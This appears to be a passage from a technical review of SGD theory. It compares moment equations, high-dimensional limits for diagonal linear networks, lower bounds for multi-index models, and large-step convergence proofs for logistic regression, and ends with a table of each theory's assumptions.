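Three recent lines of theory handle finite steps and minibatch noise together, but each has other restrictions. Moment equations track the average and spread of many SGD runs, but require the distribution of runs to stay nearly Gaussian. High-dimensional limits let the number of parameters grow until the randomness averages out, which works only for special models. Convergence proofs for the cross-entropy loss allow any step size, but cover only linear classifiers, whose loss is convex, and a restricted class of two-layer networks.

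### Equations for the average and the spread

Suppose many SGD runs start from the same parameters, each with its own random batches. After some number of steps, their positions have mean m and covariance matrix C. C describes how far the runs have spread, whereas Σ describes the noise in a single step.

Each run moves by −η times a minibatch gradient, which equals ∇L on average. The average position therefore moves by −η times the average of ∇L over all the runs. Expanding ∇L around m to second order gives

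m_next = m − η∇(L + ½tr(CH)),

where the gradient treats C as a constant. The average position descends the loss plus a penalty on curvature, and the penalty is largest in the directions where the runs have spread most.

For the spread, let δ be the displacement of one run from m, H_B the minibatch Hessian, and ξ the minibatch noise at m. To first order, a step turns δ into (I − ηH_B)δ − ηξ. Averaging δδᵀ gives

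C_next = C − η(HC + CH) + η²E[H_B C H_B] + η²Σ.

Schmid and Murray derived continuous-time versions of these two equations, with an extra term in the second that involves third derivatives of the loss. The usual SDE for SGD includes −η(HC + CH) and η²Σ but lacks η²HCH. Along a direction of curvature λ, full-batch GD multiplies the variance by (1 − ηλ)² = 1 − 2ηλ + η²λ². The η²λ² term comes from η²HCH and makes the variance grow once λ exceeds 2/η. On a parabola with constant noise, the equation for C gives the exact long-run variance, ηs²/(h(2 − ηh)), while the SDE gives the wrong value.

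If the curvature varies between batches, the mean-square stability limit drops to 2/(η(1 + κ/B)), where κ is the variance of the curvature across examples divided by its squared mean. For the two-parameter network with x² equal to 0.5 or 1.5, κ is 0.25, which gives 1.6/η at batch size 1, as before. Schmid and Murray tested the formula on a network with 545 parameters. They displaced pairs of copies by tiny opposite amounts along the top eigenvector, gave both copies the same batch, and measured whether the gap grew. The formula captured how the limit fell as the batches shrank, and the extra third-derivative term changed the limit by less than 1%.

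With full batches, the equations have a fixed point where the sharpness is 2/η and the variance equals the central flow's value for the oscillation, up to a correction of order η.

### Does SGD follow GD on average?

Beneventano writes that SGD with replacement has the same drift as GD and that only shuffling changes the average path. The penalty ½tr(CH) shows the extent to which this is true.

In the two-parameter network, GD started at the minimum (2, 0.5) stays there. With η = 0.1, inputs x = ±1, label noise of ±1 and one example per step, one step of SGD from the same point leads to (1.95, 0.3) or (2.05, 0.7) with equal probability, so the average position is still (2, 0.5). But the average gradient over those two points is (0.09, 0.041), so the second step moves the average position to (1.991, 0.496). This average gradient matches ½∇tr(CH), which is also (0.09, 0.041).

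The claim is exact for one step from a fixed point. The discrepancy in the second step is of order η³, so an expansion to order η² leaves it out, and it grows as the runs spread. Once the variance across the valley has settled at ησ²/(2 − ηS), where S is the sharpness, the penalty shrinks the imbalance u² − v² by a fraction 2η²σ²/(2 − ηS) per step. This moves the average of the SGD runs towards the flattest minimum, while GD stays where it is. The SDE underestimates this finite-step rate.

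### Tests of the moment equations

Schmid and Murray first used an eight-parameter linear network with two units in each layer. It learned two patterns of different strength and passed close to two saddles on the way. They trained 800 copies from the same starting point. When the step size was large or the batch small, the moment equations predicted the loss curve and the direction of the average update much better than gradient flow did. Near each saddle, the runs spread out along the directions of negative curvature, then drew together again as the curvature turned positive. The equations predicted the timing correctly but overestimated the spread, more so with smaller batches. Schmid and Murray dropped the largest 1% of losses before averaging, so the measured curves leave out the rare extreme runs.

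Their second test used a network with 24 hidden units and 4,753 parameters that classified handwritten zeros and ones from MNIST. They started 256 runs from a common point partway through training and followed them for 200 steps. At low and medium noise, the predicted total variance was within 10% of the measured one, over a range in which the variance changed a hundredfold. The predicted average position matched the measured one to within the sampling error of 256 runs. Leaving C out of the equations raised the error by a median of 4% to 13%, depending on the batch size. Over 200 steps, the penalty had a smaller effect than the sampling error, so this test supports the equation for the spread more strongly than the equation for the mean.

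The predictions got worse at batch sizes of 128 and below. Some runs reached very large losses, and the error in the variance grew as the tail of the losses across runs became heavier. Some groups of runs diverged at batch size 32.

This happens because the equations keep only the mean and the covariance, which fully describe a distribution only if it is Gaussian. When random curvature produces heavy tails, a few runs determine the covariance. The two-parameter network that converges to the saddle at η = 0.3 is an extreme case. The average of (u + v)² grows by a factor of 3.13 per step, so the moment equations predict that the network escapes the saddle, but hardly any run does.

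The description also fails when runs settle in different places. Suppose half of them end at the minimum (1, 1) and half at (−1, −1). Then the mean m is the origin, where no run ended, and L + ½tr(CH) equals −½, although the true average loss is zero.

Schmid and Murray also drop terms of order η² and replace the change over one step with two time derivatives. The stability limit stays exact on a quadratic loss, but growth and decay rates become approximate when ηλ is not small. For example, one GD step removes all the spread along a direction with ηλ = 1, whereas the continuous equation gives a damped oscillation that briefly makes the variance negative. Iterating the one-step update for C avoids this problem. The size of C is harder to avoid, because it has one entry for every pair of parameters. That is about 1.5 × 10¹⁶ entries for a language model with 124 million parameters, and the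 largest network in the tests had fewer than 5,000.

### Randomness that averages out over many parameters

The moment equations describe the average over many runs. In a large enough model, the loss in a single run can stay close to that average, because it sums contributions from many parameters.

García Malaxechebarría, Paquette and colleagues (2026), in *High-dimensional Limit of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*, proved this for a network that amounts to many copies of the two-parameter network. It has d pairs of parameters (uᵢ, vᵢ) and d inputs aᵢ, and its output is the sum of uᵢvᵢaᵢ divided by √d. The target is the same sum with fixed numbers βᵢ in place of uᵢvᵢ. In the simplest case the inputs are independent Gaussian variables with variance 1 and every βᵢ is 1. The average loss, or risk, is then

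R = (1/2d) Σᵢ (uᵢvᵢ − 1)²,

the average of d copies of the running example's loss.

SGD draws one fresh example per step. If e is the prediction error on that example, the step is

uᵢ → uᵢ − (η/√d) e aᵢvᵢ, vᵢ → vᵢ − (η/√d) e aᵢuᵢ.

The random part of each change is of order 1/√d, and after d steps these parts add up to order 1. The average part is only of order 1/d per step, but it always points the same way, so after d steps it is also of order 1. Each pair's path therefore stays random however large d is, but R is an average over d pairs, so its fluctuations shrink as d grows.

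The error e contains the errors of all the pairs, so for any single pair the others act as label noise with variance 2R. Each pair therefore moves on the landscape of the two-parameter network, with noise whose strength depends on how well the whole network fits. García Malaxechebarría and colleagues describe this with an SDE in which d steps take one unit of time, then derive a deterministic equation for the distribution of the pairs, from which R follows. Linear regression needs only a system of ordinary differential equations, but here uᵢ, vᵢ, βᵢ and the variance of aᵢ all interact, so they get a partial differential equation, which they solve numerically.

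The theorem covers R and many other averages over the pairs, such as the trace of the Hessian divided by d. With probability very close to 1, such an average under SGD stays within Cd^(−ε) of its deterministic value for any fixed multiple of d steps, where ε can be any number below ½. With ε near ½, making d a hundred times larger cuts the guaranteed error almost tenfold. The theorem does not require the step size to shrink.

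The equation shows what a finite step does here. Suppose that all pairs are close to minima with u² + v² = S. Then

dR/dt = −ηS(2 − ηS)R,

so the risk falls if ηS is below 2 and grows if it is above. This looks like GD's threshold, but the cause is different. The curvature of the average loss is only S/d, so GD would be stable up to ηS = 2d. The limit at 2 comes entirely from the noise. In the one-step expansion of the loss, the noise term (η²/2)tr(HΣ) is as large as the decrease η‖∇L‖², whereas the overshoot term (η²/2)∇LᵀH∇L is smaller by a factor of order d and vanishes in the limit. The theory therefore keeps finite steps where they act together with noise, but not GD's own instability.

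This also explains why an SDE can be accurate here at a fixed step size. The error of an SDE with the correct Σ(θ) comes from the mean curvature, which in this limit is negligible compared with the curvature's variation between examples. For a constant η, the equation is the small-step SDE with a different unit of time. García Malaxechebarría and colleagues report that their version tracks SGD better than the small-step SDE at large steps, but since the two equations are equivalent, the difference must come from how the experiment matched the times or simulated the equations. The new result is that the equation becomes exact as d grows, without η going to zero.

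The imbalance shrinks in this model as well. Each step multiplies uᵢ² − vᵢ² by 1 − η²e²aᵢ²/d, and over many steps the product of these factors becomes exp(−2η²∫R dt), which is the same for every pair. With S = 4 and a starting risk of 0.01, the imbalance falls by only about 0.1% at η = 0.25. At η = 0.475, where ηS is 1.9, the risk takes much longer to fall and the imbalance shrinks by 2.4%. In simulations, García Malaxechebarría and colleagues also saw runs in which the risk first rose sharply while the curvature dropped.

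The proof assumes that the inputs are independent Gaussians and that no parameter grows beyond a fixed bound. García Malaxechebarría and colleagues verify the second assumption only for a closely related network with small steps. In their experiments, the risk still became deterministic with correlated inputs, but they have no closed deterministic equation for that case.

In this setting, SGD never sees the same example twice. *High-Dimensional Limit of Stochastic Gradient Flow via Dynamical Mean-Field Theory* (Nishiyama and Imaizumi, 2026) analyses repeated passes over a dataset whose size grows in proportion to the dimension, and it allows nonlinear models. But it starts from a stochastic differential equation that approximates small-batch SGD, so its limit misses any effects of SGD that the approximation leaves out.

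### When the noise is most of the path

In the diagonal network, the gradient's pull is as large as the noise. On other problems the pull is so weak that SGD moves almost like a random walk, and Barzilai and Shamir used this to prove that SGD fails for a very long time.

These theories cover multi-index models, which are targets that depend on a d-dimensional input x only through a few hidden directions. A single-index model has one such direction, u. The simplest learner has one weight vector w, which enters through the product w·x. Each step on one example therefore changes w by −ηax, where the number a depends on the example. If a were constant and x Gaussian, w would follow a random walk with no preferred direction. After T steps, its length would be of order √(Td) and its component along u of order √T, so the cosine of the angle between w and u would stay near 1/√d. In practice, a depends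 on x and on all earlier steps. Barzilai and Shamir prove that the cosine still stays at this scale for many steps, provided that the average gradient is weak whenever w is poorly aligned with u and that rare huge values of a do not dominate.

How long this lasts depends on the target's information exponent k, the lowest degree of a polynomial of the input that correlates with the target. When the cosine is ρ, the average gradient is of order ρ^(k−1), which is d^(−(k−1)/2) at the start. Noise hides a gradient this small for about d^(k−1) steps. For the target z² exp(−z²), where z is the component of x along a unit vector u, k is 4. Up to constants and logarithms, SGD then needs about a million examples when d = 100 and about a billion when d = 1,000.

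For some targets, such as sin(u·x) where u has length √d, the loss of a two-layer network barely changes for exp(d^(1/3)) steps, even if its hidden units are also sines.

Earlier theorems of this kind replaced the minibatch noise, held the weights on a sphere, or needed tiny steps. For k = 4, one of them required η to be at most of order 1/d², whereas Barzilai and Shamir allow η up to about 1/√d. Their examples use Gaussian inputs, a fresh example at every step, and a loss that falls as the product of the output and the target grows. These problems are hard because the loss landscape is flat, not because it has bad minima. Reusing batches can beat these rates, so the bound does not carry over directly to training with many epochs. For deep networks, the bound also depends on a gradient condition that Barzilai and Shamir do not prove.

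### Large steps on the cross-entropy loss

When a linear classifier can label every example correctly, the data are called linearly separable, and the cross-entropy loss L has no minimum but approaches zero as the weights grow without limit. For inputs of length at most 1, the gradient of a linear classifier's loss has length at most √2·L, and the curvature is at most 2L. Any step size η therefore becomes stable once the loss is low enough, roughly below 1/η. The open question is how long SGD takes to reach that loss.

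In 2024 Jingfeng Wu and three co-authors proved that the loss under GD with step size η may oscillate at first, that this phase lasts at most on the order of η steps, and that the loss then falls like 1/(ηt) up to logarithms. Over T steps, setting η proportional to T gives a final loss of about 1/T², compared with 1/T for small η.

Wen, Wen and Teng (2026), in *Tight Transition Time Bounds for Separable Logistic Regression*, showed that the oscillating phase is far shorter than the 2024 bound allows. With n examples in d dimensions and a small enough margin, its worst-case length grows like (log η)^k, where η is the step size and k is the smaller of n − 2 and d − 2. For three examples in three dimensions, raising η from 10³ to 10⁶ doubles this bound but multiplies the 2024 bound by a thousand. The step size can then be exponentially large in T^(1/k), which makes the final loss exponentially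 small in T^(1/k). The logarithms arise because an example that contributes almost nothing to the gradient can become important again later, so the loss can keep oscillating after the classifier labels everything correctly. Gong and Li (2026), in *Improved Convergence of Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression*, independently proved an upper bound that is also a power of log η. They also found that if the margin is at least 1/√2, no two examples pull the weights in opposing directions and the loss never rises.

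With minibatches, SGD can leave the stable region after entering it. In *Convergence of Large-Stepsize SGD for the Cross-Entropy Loss via Stochastic Lyapunov Stability*, Emmanouilidis, MacDonald and colleagues (2026) therefore call SGD stable at a point if the next step lowers the full loss on average over batches. Batch Sharpness, by contrast, concerns the loss on the batch just used. They proved that SGD is stable in their sense wherever the loss is below a threshold L̃, which is proportional to 1/η for large η and also depends on the number of examples n, the batch size B and the margin γ. The margin measures how clearly the best linear classifier of unit size separates the classes.

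Their June 2026 paper describes three phases:

- In the unstable phase the loss can oscillate and spike. For K classes, the smallest expected loss in the first t steps is still at most (K − 1 + ln²(γ²ηt) + η²(1 + 1/B)²)/(γ²ηt). For large η this is about η/(γ²t), so the bound by itself gives no reason to prefer large steps.
- In the intermediate phase SGD has reached the stable region, but an unlucky batch can push it out. The chance of this at the next step is at most of order exp(−B/(ηL^(3/2))), which vanishes as the loss falls. If SGD does leave, it returns within a bounded number of steps with high probability.
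- In the stable phase the expected loss falls like 1/t, up to logarithms, for as long as SGD stays inside.

This left open whether SGD keeps entering and leaving the stable region. *SGD with Large Learning Rates* (Emmanouilidis, Xu and colleagues, 2026) settled the question. Inside the stable region, the expected loss never rises from one step to the next. A non-negative quantity with this property has at most a 1 in q chance of ever climbing to q times its starting value. Once the loss has fallen to (δ/3)L̃, the chance that it ever returns to L̃ is therefore at most δ/3. With probability at least 1 − δ, SGD reaches this lower level and then stays in the stable region permanently, and its loss falls like 1/(ηt), with no logarithmic factors. Setting η = cT for a small constant c gives a final loss of order 1/T², the same rate proved for GD in 2024.

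The theorem allows only a tiny constant c. With 100 examples, batches of 80, a margin of 0.1 and δ = 0.1, the bound on the time to reach the lower level is about 4 × 10⁷ times η, ignoring constants and logarithms. c can then be only about 10⁻⁸, so η = cT would exceed 1 only in runs of more than about 10⁸ steps. On a simple two-class problem with the same number of examples and batch size, the final loss fell at a rate close to 1/T² with much larger c, between 0.0005 and 0.004, in runs of up to 6,400 steps. The SGD result still falls short of the GD results because its proof bounds the time to stability in proportion to η rather than to a power of log η.

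An unstable phase is one of several routes to acceleration, although Emmanouilidis and colleagues call it essential. *Exponential Convergence of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent for Separable Logistic Regression* (2026) shows that GD with a simple schedule of growing steps converges exponentially without becoming unstable, and that SGD comes close to this rate if the step size follows the local curvature.

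All of these results depend on the curvature vanishing together with the loss. In *Large Stepsizes Accelerate Gradient Descent for Regularized Logistic Regression*, Wu, Marion and Bartlett (2025) added a penalty on the size of the weights, which creates a finite minimum with positive curvature. Large steps still help, because the number of GD steps grows with the square root of the condition number (the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature) rather than the condition number itself. But GD can now settle at the minimum only if the step size is below a limit, as on a parabola.

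Both papers by Emmanouilidis and colleagues extend their results to two-layer networks, whose loss is not convex. The data must still be linearly separable, and only the first layer learns. The slope of the activation function must lie between α and 1, with α above 1/(1 + γ). For a margin γ of 0.1, the slope must stay between 0.91 and 1 everywhere, so the hidden units are nearly linear. The November experiments on features from CIFAR-10 images used the activation 0.95z + 0.05 tanh(z). The two-parameter network falls outside the theorem because both of its layers learn. Its curvature u² + v² can grow without limit while uv, and therefore the loss, stays the same.

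### What each theory assumes

| Theory | Model | Step size | Noise | Time span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moment equations | Any smooth network small enough to store C | η small, but η times the curvature may be near 2 | Independent batches, and runs that spread roughly like a Gaussian | Until tails grow or runs settle in different minima (200 steps in the MNIST test) |
| High-dimensional limit | Diagonal linear networks with very many parameters | Any fixed η that keeps the parameters bounded | One fresh Gaussian example per step | Any fixed multiple of d steps |
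| Lower bounds for multi-index models | Networks whose first layer is linear | Up to about 1/√d | One fresh example per step, with bounded gradients | Up to about d^(k−1) steps, or exponentially many for periodic targets |
| Large-step convergence proofs | Linear classifiers and nearly linear two-layer networks on separable data | Any | Independent batches, with noise that fades as the loss falls | The whole run, with probability 1 − δ |

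The theories also differ in what they predict. The moment equations give a path and a spread for a particular network. The high-dimensional limit gives the whole loss curve of a single run, but not the path of any one parameter. The convergence proofs give an upper limit on the loss, and the lower bounds give only the length of time during which SGD makes no progress.

Only the moment equations contain both GD's instability at 2/η and the lower limit caused by differences between batches. The convergence proofs allow for both effects but bound them together, so they cannot show which one caused a spike in the loss.

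None of the theories covers shuffled data. The moment equations and the convergence proofs assume independently drawn batches, and the diagonal-network theorem and the lower bounds assume a fresh example at every step. Nishiyama and Imaizumi allow repeated passes over a dataset, but replace the batches with the continuous noise of an SDE. Emmanouilidis and colleagues call shuffling an important extension. It would need different tools, because their proofs rely on each batch being independent of earlier ones.
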